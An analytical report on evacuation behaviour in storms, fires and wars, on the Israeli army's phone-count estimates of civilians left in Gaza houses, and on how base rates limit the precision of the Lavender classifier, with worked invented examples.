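*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) is a meta-analysis that combined 38 studies of how people responded to real hurricane warnings with 11 studies of what people expected to do in an imagined storm, so that one odd sample would matter less. People were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a high-risk area, saw the weather worsening or others leaving, or expected the storm to hit them hard. Age, income and similar traits had weaker effects.

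*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014), an earlier version of the analysis, reports each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when a trait doesn't help to predict who leaves. Age averaged −0.01 across 22 studies of real storms, and income averaged 0.01 across 29. Of the income studies, four found that richer households were more likely to leave, six found that they were less likely, and 19 found no clear difference.

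Homeownership was a slightly stronger predictor, with a correlation of −0.10 with evacuation. If half of all households own their homes and half of all households leave, that means 45 percent of owners and 55 percent of renters leave.

These results don't fit the expectation that storms leave the old and the poor behind, as the war did in Donetsk region. In UNHCR's Ukrainian surveys, 39 percent of older people and 23 percent of younger people said they would probably remain without help. If about half of the respondents were over 60, that gap amounts to a correlation of roughly −0.17 between being older and leaving, which is stronger than in any of Huang's 22 storm studies. The comparison is rough, because UNHCR asked about intentions and most of the storm studies asked about what people had done. But leaving for a hurricane usually means a few nights away, while people who leave Donetsk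 region may never go home, a prospect that probably deters a pensioner more than a 35-year-old.

The storm surveys may also miss the people who find it hardest to leave. Huang's own surveys went out by post, so they excluded anyone who died in the storm. An average across all adults can also hide a sharp drop in evacuation among the very old, since a healthy 65-year-old with a car can leave as easily as anyone.

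### Who died in Hurricane Katrina?

Before Katrina struck the Louisiana coast in August 2005, about 350,000 of the roughly 460,000 people in New Orleans left, so about one in four stayed. Leaving generally required a car or a friend with one, money, and a job that allowed time off. Two weeks later, interviewers questioned 680 randomly chosen evacuees in shelters around Houston and found that they were poorer and more likely to be Black than the population of New Orleans. But people with money or relatives elsewhere were less likely to need a shelter, so this survey probably overstates how poor the people who stayed were.

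Brunkard, Namulanda and Ratard (2008), in *Hurricane Katrina Deaths, Louisiana, 2005*, identified 971 deaths in the state. People aged 75 or over were 49 percent of the dead but less than 6 percent of the population, so their risk of dying was at least 15 times that of younger people. Older people may have been less likely to leave, because of earlier false alarms, fear of looters or dependence on medical routines, and they were also more likely to die once the water came. Brunkard and colleagues think both contributed.

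We can't tell from the deaths how much each explanation contributed. If people over 75 were twice as likely to stay, they must also have been more than seven times as likely to die when they did. The false-alarm explanation is the weakest part of the account. *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (Mensour, 2024) reports that the 2016 meta-analysis found no effect of past unnecessary evacuations on later decisions.

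The places where people died help reconcile Katrina with the weak result for age. Brunkard and colleagues knew where 877 victims died or were recovered, and 298 of them were in hospitals or nursing homes. Whether those people left depended on staff and ambulances, and a household survey would have missed them.

### Recent storms and fires

A newer survey also found only a weak link between age and staying. Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues (2026), in *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County*, collected 1,324 online responses in a Florida county that Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit within two weeks of each other in 2024. About half of the respondents were under a mandatory order each time. For Helene, 68 percent of all respondents and 63 percent of those over 65 stayed at home. For Milton, the figures were 29 and 31 percent. Three quarters of the respondents were women and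 92 percent were white, so the sample doesn't represent the county. People without internet access couldn't answer.

The same survey shows that a group can be over-represented among those who stay even if its members are not especially unwilling to leave. More than half of the people who stayed despite a mandatory order were over 65, although over-65s were only 29 percent of respondents. This may be because many older people live near the beaches, where the orders applied. To find out whether older people were also less willing to leave, a researcher would need to know how many of them were under an order, and armies seldom know that about an enemy town.

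The two storms also show how quickly a stay rate can change. Of the people who stayed under an order for Helene, only 15 percent stayed for Milton two weeks later. Their age and income had not changed, but the forecast was worse, the orders covered more of the county, and many of them had just had seawater in their homes.

*Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of Facebook users in squares of about 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres during the Palisades and Eaton fires, which hit Los Angeles in January 2025, with the average before the fires. At the peak, about 60 percent of users had left the Palisades evacuation zones and about 40 percent had left the Eaton zones. The method counts only users who share their location, and a square can include streets outside the evacuation zone.

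When an order arrived made a large difference. East Altadena received its order at 8 p.m., and people soon began to leave. West Altadena, across Lake Avenue, received its order at 3:25 a.m., more than nine hours after the Eaton fire started, and departures there rose only after that. Fifteen of the fire's 17 victims died in the area that got its first order at 3:25 a.m. Many of these people were probably asleep, but an observer who knew only that they had not left might have called them stubborn.

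### From the warning to the road

To leave, a person has to receive the warning, believe it, have somewhere to go, have the means to get there and be allowed through. To use invented figures, if nine in ten people manage each of these five steps, and the steps are independent, 59 percent leave. If only half of a group has the means to travel and everything else stays the same, 33 percent of that group leave. A modest loss at every step can therefore leave a large share of a town behind even if nobody refuses to go.

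People who have no working phone, are asleep or are cut off often never receive the warning. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) lists access to smartphones and navigation apps among the things that help households respond quickly. War adds other obstacles, such as the blackouts in Gaza and Islamic State's ban on phones in Mosul.

How serious people expect a hurricane to be strongly affects whether they stay. Only 22 percent of the Pinellas residents who stayed under an order for Helene expected the storm to be very or extremely serious for their community. ZOiS found that perceived risk mattered less near the Ukrainian front, possibly because nearly everyone there knows the danger, so those who leave and those who stay differ more in money, health and attachment to home.

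Some people stay because they have no relatives elsewhere and can't pay rent, so they have nowhere to go. People in Ukraine and Gaza often gave this reason, and it matters in the United States too. *Disaster preparedness and response among individuals or their immediate family members* reports a national survey that included 284 people who lacked legal status or had a close relative who did. As reasons for ignoring evacuation orders, 177 of them named the lack of a safe place to go, 181 lack of money and 165 lack of transport.

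Old, sick and disabled people who stay do so mostly because they lack the means to leave, and the relatives who care for them stay too. Children can make a household more or less likely to leave. The wildfire paper notes that dependants, including children and elderly relatives, often make households hesitate, but in Huang's storm studies households with children were, if anything, slightly more likely to leave. In Donetsk region, forced evacuation took children out faster than adults.

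War differs most from a storm at the step of being allowed through. Police close roads before a hurricane, but they don't send men back into the flood zone. American troops at Fallujah turned back men of military age, and IS tried to stop everyone in Mosul. Some people stop at this step without anyone turning them back. In the national survey, 175 of the 284 did not feel safe leaving, and some Ukrainian men put off evacuating because they might meet army recruiters. At the earlier steps, people drop out because of poor health, lack of money or bad luck, but at a checkpoint soldiers often use sex and age to decide who gets through.

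### People who choose to stay

Some people could leave and decide not to. In *Pet Ownership and Evacuation Prior to Hurricane Irene*, 26 pet owners who stayed for the 2011 storm gave watching over their property as the most important reason, while two named a physical disability and one named transport. Men stayed in Fallujah to guard their homes from looters. But owning a home does not have the same effect everywhere. In Pinellas County, between 82 and 86 percent of the people who stayed under an order were homeowners, about the same share as among all respondents (about 85 percent).

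Others stay to look after someone. Some Pinellas residents wanted to be near relatives with medical or mobility problems, as did the journalist in Gaza City whose elderly mother needed constant care. It is hard to say whether such a person chose to stay. A son who could leave only by abandoning his mother could be recorded in a survey as either unwilling or unable to go, depending on how the question was worded. So could the Ukrainians who said they would refuse to leave because they had nowhere to go.

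Fear of being unable to return varies more from place to place. One Pinellas respondent complained that residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Helene "were kept from Treasure Island for days". Palestinians in Gaza feared permanent exile, whereas few people in UNHCR's Ukrainian surveys worried about being unable to return.

### The war cases side by side

The stay rates in the table are for civilians only, except in Gaza, where the counts did not separate civilians from fighters.

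| Place and time | Estimated stay rate | Groups over-represented | What blocked departure | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallujah, November 2004 | 2 percent or less on most later estimates, up to 20 percent on the highest | Men aged 15 to 55; people too old, sick or poor to leave | American troops turned men back; Iraqi curfew and road closures | Poor: no full count, and estimates differ widely |
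| Southern Lebanon, 2006 | Unknown | Unknown; at least 54 percent of the deaths investigated were women and children | Not established | Fair on the dead, poor on who stayed |
| Mosul, 2016 to 2017 | Unknown; nearly 900,000 people fled | People over 50; villagers whom IS had moved into the city | IS killings and locked doors; Iraqi leaflets telling people to stay | Good on surveyed households, but none covers families with no survivors |
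| Raqqa, 2017 | Unknown | Unknown; families sheltered in basements | The coalition's encirclement made escape harder | Fair on deaths, poor on who stayed |
| Northern Gaza, October to November 2023 | 29 to 75 percent | Households with someone too ill, old or pregnant to travel | Fire on the main road; Hamas urged people to stay | Poor: rival estimates, few interviews |
| Far north of Gaza, October to December 2024 | About a third | Unclear; most of the last people to leave Beit Hanoun were women and children | Siege and fighting; troops detained men | Poor: the UN had almost no access |
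| Gaza City, September to October 2025 | 10 to 20 percent, or about 60 percent if the UN's count of journeys is right | People too poor, sick or disabled to travel | Cost and insecurity; possibly fear of checkpoints | Fair: many estimates, but mostly from the two sides |
| Ukrainian-held Donetsk region, November 2025 to November 2026 | About 26 percent | Older people, at 40 to 55 percent of civilians | Russian drones on the roads | Best: official counts and large surveys, but little from areas of active fighting |

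These percentages can't be ranked because some cover the weeks after a warning and others a year of gradual evacuation, and because the starting populations of Fallujah and Gaza City were disputed.

Some people stayed in every case. Wherever anyone looked closely at households or individuals, they found civilians who could not travel and healthy adults who had stayed with them or with their homes. This was true in Fallujah, Gaza and Ukraine, and probably in Mosul, though IS's violence makes it hard to tell who there would otherwise have left. The evidence from southern Lebanon and Raqqa is about the dead, so it can't show why people had stayed.

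### How far does a pattern travel?

The groups that stay can differ from one hurricane to the next, even within the same country. Black residents were over-represented in the Houston shelters after Katrina, but *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample*, a survey of 2,557 people on the US Gulf Coast who had been exposed to a hurricane in 2017, found that Black and Hispanic residents were more likely than others to have left. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits* reports that in the two storms of 2024, people on coasts with frequent hurricanes were much more likely to leave than people inland.

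Most of the research also comes from one country. Evidence Aid's *Predictors for evacuation prior to disasters caused by natural hazards* (2024) describes a review of 83 articles, 71 of them about evacuations in the United States or by researchers there. A model trained on those studies would be based on people who mostly have cars and expect to go home within days, and it would have no data on checkpoints. The sequence of steps does apply elsewhere, because an analyst can ask in any town who lacks a phone, a destination or a way past the soldiers. But the proportion of people who lack each one has to come from local data.

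The share of adult men among those who stay is the figure that transfers least well from one setting to another. In storms, men are only slightly overrepresented. Huang found a correlation of 0.08 between being a woman and leaving, which would make men about 54 percent of those who stay if half of the population were men and half of everyone left. Men were 55 percent of Katrina's dead in Orleans Parish, which covers New Orleans, against 47 percent of its residents. Both figures have weaknesses, because the surveys record one respondent for a whole household and men may also have died more often because they took more risks during the flood. But they suggest that a small surplus of men can arise among those who stay even without fighting.

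In war, whoever controls the exits can have a far larger effect on the share of military-age men among those who remain. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, all civilians, of whom 2,500 are men of military age. If one in five people in every group stays, 500 of the 2,000 who remain are men of military age, or 25 percent. If soldiers turn back all these men and the other groups leave as before, the men make up 2,500 of the 4,000 who remain, or about 63 percent, and the town looks like a garrison from the air. Guards who killed only the men among those who tried to leave, as IS did at times in Mosul, would lower the share.

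## How do armies estimate how many civilians are left, and how wrong can they be?

Stay rates describe whole towns, but an officer planning a strike needs an estimate of how many civilians are in one building. In Gaza the Israeli army has made these estimates by counting mobile phones. Outsiders know a good deal about the method because the army invited reporters into its control room, soldiers later described the arithmetic, and the army apparently put some of the data online by mistake.

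### The control room in Beersheba

In October 2023 reporters visited an office at the army's southern headquarters in Beersheba. According to a Human Rights Watch review of four of the army's digital tools, large screens there showed a map of Gaza divided into about 620 blocks, each coloured by how many of its residents had left. The system followed more than a million phones. That must have been nearly every phone in Gaza, since the territory's telecommunications ministry had counted 1,041,198 active subscriptions before the war.

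Software can use the towers a phone contacts to place it in an area rather than at an address, which is presumably why the army works with blocks. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis of the method in Just Security, the system compares phone and Wi-Fi activity in a block with the pre-war level and treats the result as the share of residents still there.

The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (December 2023) described data analysts, lawyers and Arabic translators working in the room below three screens of drone footage and a fourth showing Al Jazeera. Some blocks in the south were blue, meaning that up to three times the normal population was sheltering there. An Israeli military source said in the Jewish News Syndicate's *How the IDF is reducing civilian casualties in Gaza* that the centre also used information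 from international aid organisations.

The army used the map to steer evacuees, but officers told journalists that it also helped the army decide what it could do in a place and which weapons to use. JNS's *IDF prepares for next stages of unprecedented Gaza evacuation effort* reports that ground, air and naval units all received the live data.

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the army's public evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures, information about civilian movements, the army's presence, the number of attacks so far and the surnames of the largest extended families. The troop positions matched those of mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army had used the data for. It sent the army detailed questions in May, but the army had not answered them when the review came out in September.

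The population figures were consistent with a census about ten years old. Just Security points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people had not been born by then. A household of ten in such a census would have about 13 members now if nobody had died or moved out, so an estimate that starts from the old figure is too low even before the army counts phones.

### From a block to a house

To estimate how many people are in a house, the software first works out how many lived there before the war from the building's size and a list of its residents. It then reduces that number by the proportion of people who seem to have left the neighbourhood, so if half have left, a house of ten counts as five. Intelligence officers described this method in Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Other sources gave the same account in +972's *Israel is falsely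 designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025). For example, in an area that the army judged 80 percent evacuated, a house of ten counted as two.

The calculation assumes that every house in the area has lost the same proportion of its residents, so it can produce fractions of a person. One officer told Abraham that the model "was not connected to reality" and recalled an attack on a house where several families were hiding together without the unit's knowledge.

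Intelligence staff used to spend a lot of time checking how many people were in a house before a strike. Abraham's sources said the army largely gave this up after 7 October 2023 because the automatic calculation was faster. The New York Times also found that the army "often relied on a crude statistical model" instead of extensive surveillance of individual buildings, according to ThePrint. But practice may have varied. In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, two people familiar with the systems said software also analysed drone footage to count civilians.

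### Where the 25 percent threshold comes from

TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death* (2024) reported that the system approved the bombing of buildings in northern Gaza if less than 25 percent of the population seemed to be there. It credited the Post's investigation, where the figure comes from one unnamed soldier whose unit had to estimate civilian casualties for the bombing of about 50 buildings. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower, then divided that by the number estimated to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the building turned green and could be passed to a commander, who decided whether to bomb. TRT World left out the commander and attributed the figure to several soldiers.

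The soldier's version of the formula is cruder than the one Just Security describes because it compares the number of phones with the number of people, not with an earlier number of phones. Gaza had about 45 phones for every 100 people before the war. If analysts counted each phone as one person, a district that nobody had left would score 45 percent, and as people left, it would turn green while more than half of its residents were still at home. The soldier said the formula ignored children without phones and phones that were switched off, though the analysts may have made a correction the soldier didn't mention.

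The soldier was not the first to give a figure of this kind, and accounts of what green meant differ.

| Reported | Account | What green meant |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The New York Times, as summarised by Abraham | Relatively cleared of residents (as was yellow) |
| December 2023 | The Washington Post, from its visit to the control room | "Up to 75 percent" of residents had fled |
| December 2024 | One soldier, in the Post investigation in the NZ Herald | 25 percent occupancy or less |
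| Mid-2025 | One intelligence source, in +972 Magazine | 0 to 20 percent of residents remained |

The Post probably meant 75 percent or more, because "up to 75 percent" would literally make a fully occupied block green. In that case, the threshold dates back to the map officials showed reporters in December 2023. The soldier added that analysts applied it to buildings on a strike list. The limit may have changed by 2025, or the source may have remembered it differently.

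### Khan Younis in May 2025

Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in May 2025 the army was bombing homes and killing families while its records showed the homes as empty or nearly so. One said the evacuation tables for Khan Younis, in southern Gaza, showed the whole area as green, "and it clearly wasn't". Many residents had been unable or unwilling to leave.

That month an air strike in Khan Younis hit the home of a doctor, Alaa al-Najjar, and killed nine of her ten children. Her husband died of his wounds some days later. In a press release, the army called its targets "suspects" and described Khan Younis as evacuated. Nobody has published the army's estimate for the house. If the army did apply the formula and assumed that 80 percent of residents had left, it would have counted two or three people in this family of twelve.

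+972 Magazine also reported that the number of civilians killed in one bombed school was three times the number of people the army had estimated were there. Some people usually survive a strike, so the true number present was probably more than three times the estimate. A school has no pre-war residents to multiply by a percentage, so the army must have reached its figure some other way. The case is evidence that the army's estimates could be badly wrong, but it doesn't test the formula for houses.

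All of this comes from anonymous sources in +972 Magazine, which is very critical of the war and published their account without the reply it had requested from the army. The description of the calculation is still credible because it matches what other soldiers had told Abraham and The Washington Post.

The sources blamed most of the civilian deaths on the army's rules rather than on bad estimates. According to +972 Magazine, those rules had allowed officers to kill up to 20 civilians in a house to reach one junior militant, so a correct count of nine relatives would not have stopped a strike. The New York Times reported that the army halved its limits from November 2023, but a limit of ten would still have allowed that strike. An underestimate would change the decision mainly when a house was crowded.

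### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, although one phone for every two people is close to Gaza's pre-war ratio. Suppose a block has 10,000 people in 1,000 houses and 5,000 phones. After a warning, 2,500 people stay, and 30 percent of them have a working phone. The system detects 750 phones, 15 percent of the earlier number, so it assigns each house 1.5 people, or 15 percent of the original 10. A quarter of the residents actually stayed, so the true average is 2.5.

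Now suppose those 2,500 people have moved into 100 of the houses, perhaps because these have basements or a working well. Each of the 100 holds 25 people, and the other 900 are empty.

| | System's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| People left in the block | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Share remaining | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| Average per house | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| People in an occupied house | 1.5 | 25 |

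The estimate for an occupied house is too low by a factor of almost 17 because of two separate errors. Before the war there were 50 working phones per 100 residents, and now there are 30, so the system finds only three fifths of the people who stayed. Those people are also crowded together, so an occupied house holds ten times as many people as the average house. Correcting the phone count would remove only the smaller error. An officer who knew the exact stay rate would still expect 2.5 people in a house that held 25.

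Crowding would matter less if the army bombed houses at random. A hundred random strikes would hit about ten crowded houses with 250 people in them, or 2.5 people per strike. But an army looking for a person attacks houses where it believes somebody is. If all 100 strikes hit occupied houses, there would be 2,500 people inside, while the system would have predicted 150, and the errors would not cancel out over many strikes.

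People under bombardment crowd together. In Mosul, a painter counted 75 people in a house that normally held ten at most, and the blue blocks on the army's map showed the same crowding on a larger scale. In Gaza City, an Israeli military source told JNS that nearly the entire population of the Shejaiya district had left. Amjad al-Sheikh, a resident of the district who lost 11 relatives in a bombardment on 2 December 2023, told Abraham that 14 residential buildings had come down with people inside. The military source may have been describing a later date. Even if not, both accounts could be true, because 14 full buildings are a tiny part of a large district.

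The 30 percent in the example could be much lower in practice. Israel had cut all power lines to Gaza, and Gaza's only power station had stopped for lack of fuel. On the evening of 4 December 2023, the day The Washington Post described the control room at work, Gaza lost almost all communications. Unless the army corrected for this, a count taken that night would have shown almost every block as deserted. Damage to a single tower could have a similar effect on the blocks around it.

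### Families that leave or stay together

Even a perfect count of the people left in an area can produce wrong estimates for individual houses. If an area has 1,000 houses of ten people each and 80 percent of the residents have left, the formula assigns two people to every house. But if each household leaves or stays together, 200 houses hold ten people and 800 are empty.

If an officer knows that the target is at home, the house is not one of the 800 empty ones. It probably holds all ten people, including nine of the target's relatives, but the formula estimates only 1.8. The evidence that justifies the attack is therefore also evidence that the estimate is too low, and a system that stores the evidence and the estimate separately will not correct for this.

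Some men stay after sending their families away, as Yehya Qasem did in Jabalia. If four in ten targets had done so, the expected number of relatives in the house would be 5.4, still three times the formula's estimate.

In the Site Management Cluster's August 2025 survey in Gaza City, 84 percent of those planning to move said they would go with their immediate household only. This fits the idea that households move together. It also suggests that relatives in neighbouring flats would decide separately, so if four related families live in a building, three might leave while the fourth stays. The sample was small, and respondents were describing plans rather than actual moves.

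Other evidence suggests that some households split up. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure tracked displacement in the first months of the war, mainly with data from Facebook's advertising system. They found that women were at first more likely than men to move, while people could still identify safer destinations, according to *New study uses digital data to monitor unprecedented population displacement in Gaza*, from Oxford's Department of Sociology. Weam and Mirvat, who fled Gaza City in 2025, each had to leave children behind. The pattern in Gaza was probably between households leaving whole and each losing a few members, but the formula is right only if every house empties at the same rate.

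The list of residents can also be wrong about who is in a building. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at eight in the evening but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. Two other families with children were in the building.

### What the army says, and what phone counts do well

Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told The New York Times in October 2023 that the monitoring was "not a 100 percent perfect system" but gave officers the information they needed to decide. The army told +972 in 2024 that it examined "each target" individually and assessed the collateral damage expected from each attack. It told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the army also acknowledged to The New York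 Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, but maintained that its methods were lawful and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians.

These statements don't make clear whether the army applied a block's average to single houses. An officer could run the formula separately for each house and call that an individual assessment, even though all the information about who had left would come from the neighbourhood as a whole.

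The method is fast and covers all of Gaza at once. Inspectors could not have kept up when 700,000 people left the north within two weeks in October 2023. Just Security expects the army to argue that better intelligence was out of reach in those early days and that a statistical estimate was better than no data. It accepts that this may be true in some cases, perhaps many. But it notes that Gaza is only about 25 miles long and that drones watch it around the clock, so the army could usually have looked at a building before bombing it.

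Statistical estimates can be more accurate than traditional intelligence. During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured and damaged German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed that it was 245. Just Security cites this as a reason not to dismiss estimates of civilian presence based on phones. But the tank estimate worked because factories numbered tanks in a regular way, which the fighting did not change. The link between phones and people is much less stable, because during war batteries run out, towers are destroyed and people crowd together.

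A high phone count is also more reliable than a low one. Five hundred active phones in a block almost certainly mean that many people are there, while 50 phones could mean 60 people or 600. The counts are therefore useful for finding crowded places to avoid or seeing where a warning has had no effect, but they are poor evidence that a place is empty.

### What checking the estimates would take

The army could have tested the formula before a strike by looking at some houses. The soldier in the Post's investigation said that without AI the army might have phoned residents to find out whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. The army was able to call residents, since in September 2025 someone from the military phoned Shireen's family in al-Shati camp and addressed them by name.

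In the invented block, inspectors who closely checked 30 random houses would find about three of the 100 crowded ones, with about a 4 percent chance of finding none. A single house with 25 people in it would show that the formula had failed there. But the inspectors would have to be good at finding people who are hiding, and the observers in al-Jadida missed more than a hundred people.

Analysts also need to know what share of the remaining people have a working phone. If 750 phones are working, there are 5,000 people when the share is 15 percent and about 1,700 when it is 45 percent. A phone survey can't measure that share because it reaches only people whose phones work. Someone has to ask in person, for instance by interviewing people who have just left the block.

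Comparing phone counts with independent data would help estimate how many civilians remain in a district. The Oxford researchers combined the Facebook data with population estimates, satellite images, and records of fighting and evacuation orders. Satellite images can show tents disappearing, as they did in Gaza City in 2025, but not who is inside a building, so they are little help with a single house.

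After a strike, an army can compare the number of people it expected with the number who were there. In earlier Gaza wars, Israeli intelligence listened to calls between bereaved relatives to find out how many civilians had died. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this check for strikes on junior militants to save time. Without it, officers could not tell that the formula was failing. Just Security argues that the army should have fed such counts back into the model, since it could do this after the strike, without time pressure.

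To check an estimate of how many people were in a bombed house, investigators have to ask survivors and neighbours, because a death count leaves out everyone who survived. If 25 people were inside and eight died, the death count alone would make an estimate of eight look correct. Bombed houses are also an unusual sample, since the army chose them because it thought someone was there.

Other armies have not done this well either. A 2018 American study, co-authored by Larry Lewis of the research organisation CNA, concluded that the US process for estimating collateral damage had "never been calibrated with real world data", according to Defense Daily. The study recommended comparing past estimates with what happened, and noted that this might reveal overestimates in some cases. Armies have created offices that could supply the data. *Leveraging data to reduce civilian harm* (2025), from the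 UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists casualty-tracking cells in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan and the African Union's mission in Somalia.

### Has anyone used the method in a later war?

The Israeli army had tools it could use elsewhere. The Washington Post's investigation describes one of them, an app called Map It that gave soldiers live estimates of likely civilian casualties in evacuated areas. Israel has since issued broad evacuation warnings in Lebanon, including one on 13 June 2026 for more than 20 places, among them the city of Nabatieh, according to CNA's *Lebanon reports strikes on south as Israel issues broad evacuation warnings* (2026).

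Israel also uses phone data to choose targets in Lebanon, according to *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Bulos, 2026, Los Angeles Times). Tracking one man's phone is a different task from counting who is left in a village, but an army that can do the first probably has much of the data for the second. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether Israel estimates the number of people in Lebanese houses as it did in Gaza, or whether any other army has copied the formula.

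## What does the base rate do to a system that labels people as fighters?

The Israeli army estimated how many people were in a house by counting phones. It used other software, called Lavender, to judge which of Gaza's residents were fighters. Six intelligence officers described Lavender to Abraham in 2024. It scores almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

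Developers gave Lavender data about known members, and the software looked for similar patterns in the records of everyone else. Those records include phone locations, payments, drone footage and family ties, according to Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak in the interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026). A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence unit that ran the project, describes a very similar system. His examples of signs that could raise a person's score include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

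Officers chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. The list peaked at 37,000 people, but the number kept changing because the officers moved the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said they attacked "at a lower threshold" on days when they ran out of targets. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, police and civil defence workers began to appear on the list.

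About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers act on the marks without examining the intelligence behind them. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

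### A database or a classifier?

The Israeli army (IDF) rejects most of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied using artificial intelligence to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently. Israel has also likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026).

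But the army did have a tool that made predictions. Human Rights Watch found a February 2023 presentation in which the unit's head of AI described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. In a lecture that Abraham obtained, the same officer said the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and stressed that people make the final decision.

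Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that both accounts may be accurate, because the army describes how analysts are supposed to use the tool and the officers describe how they used it in the first weeks of the war. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on anonymous sources. In a reply to Elliott, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected to relying on them, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

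The base rate matters whoever is right. A list of suspects that analysts compile from a database also contains wrong names, and the proportion that are wrong depends partly on what share of the people they searched were fighters.

### How much does staying behind reveal?

The effect of a warning is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the number of fighters divided by the number of civilians. A town with 3,750 fighters and 250,000 civilians has odds of 0.015, or three fighters for every 200 civilians. After a warning, the number of fighters shrinks in line with their stay rate, and the number of civilians in line with theirs. So:

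odds after the warning = odds before × (fighters' stay rate ÷ civilians' stay rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of staying. Suppose 80 percent of the fighters and 16 percent of the civilians stay, leaving 3,000 fighters and 40,000 civilians. The ratio is 80 ÷ 16 = 5, so the odds that a person is a fighter rise fivefold, from 0.015 to 0.075, but fighters are still only 7 percent of the people left.

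These numbers are invented, although 16 percent is within the range of the better estimates for Gaza City in autumn 2025. Nobody has published a measured stay rate for fighters, so an army that knows how many civilians have left knows only the denominator of the ratio. If fighters leave as readily as civilians do, the ratio is 1 and staying is not evidence either way. In Fallujah, American officials believed that many insurgents had slipped out with the civilians. If only 8 percent of the fighters had stayed in the invented town, the odds that someone who stayed was a fighter would have halved, and staying would have been evidence of being a civilian.

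Even if every fighter stayed, fighters would be less than 9 percent of the people remaining in the town. They would be half only if 98.5 percent of the 250,000 civilians left and 3,750 stayed.

The ratio also differs between groups. If 60 percent of civilians who cannot walk stay behind, their staying has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3, assuming that fighters who cannot walk are as likely to stay as other fighters. There were presumably few fighters in that group to begin with. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the relatives who stay to look after them. But an observer who sees such a relative only as a healthy man in an evacuated street will apply the factor of 5.

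### A classifier in the evacuated town

Suppose the army runs a classifier on the 43,000 people who remain, and the classifier correctly labels 90 percent of the fighters and 90 percent of the civilians. It labels 2,700 of the 3,000 fighters as fighters, along with 4,000 of the 40,000 civilians. Only 2,700 of the 6,700 people it labels as fighters are fighters, a precision of about 40 percent.

The odds formula gives the same answer. The system marks 90 percent of fighters and 10 percent of civilians, so a mark is nine times as common among fighters. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.075 by 9 gives 0.675, or 27 marked fighters for every 40 marked civilians. The table applies the same classifier to populations with different base rates.

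| Population | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The town before the warning | 1.5 percent | 12 percent |
| The town after the warning | 7 percent | 40 percent |
| One person in five is a fighter | 20 percent | 69 percent |
| One person in two is a fighter | 50 percent | 90 percent |

After the warning, a label is more than three times as likely to be correct, but most labels are still wrong. An officer who assumed that half of the remaining people were fighters would think that nine labels in ten were right. For Fallujah, where estimates of the share of fighters ran from 6 to 86 percent, the same classifier would have had a precision between 36 and 98 percent.

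An analyst could catch the mistake by counting the people the classifier marked. If half of the 43,000 people were fighters, it would have marked 21,500, over three times as many as it did.

To raise precision to 95 percent while still catching 2,700 fighters, the classifier could mark no more than 142 civilians. Its false-alarm rate, the share of civilians it marks, would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.36 percent, or one civilian in 280.

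### What "90 percent accurate" means

In the invented town, the classifier correctly labels 90 percent of each group. Lavender's 90 percent is instead a measure of precision, because intelligence staff sampled people the software had already marked and counted how many belonged to Hamas. On that reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak were not members. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* interprets the figure the same way and concludes that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified.

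Other sources leave unclear what their error rate measures. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) refers to a "10% identification error margin", which could mean that 10 percent of marks are wrong or that 10 percent of civilians are wrongly marked. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which people who aren't targets get classified as targets, but some of its examples use the phrase for the share of marks that are wrong. In the invented town, the classifier wrongly marks 10 percent of civilians, and 60 percent of its marks are wrong.

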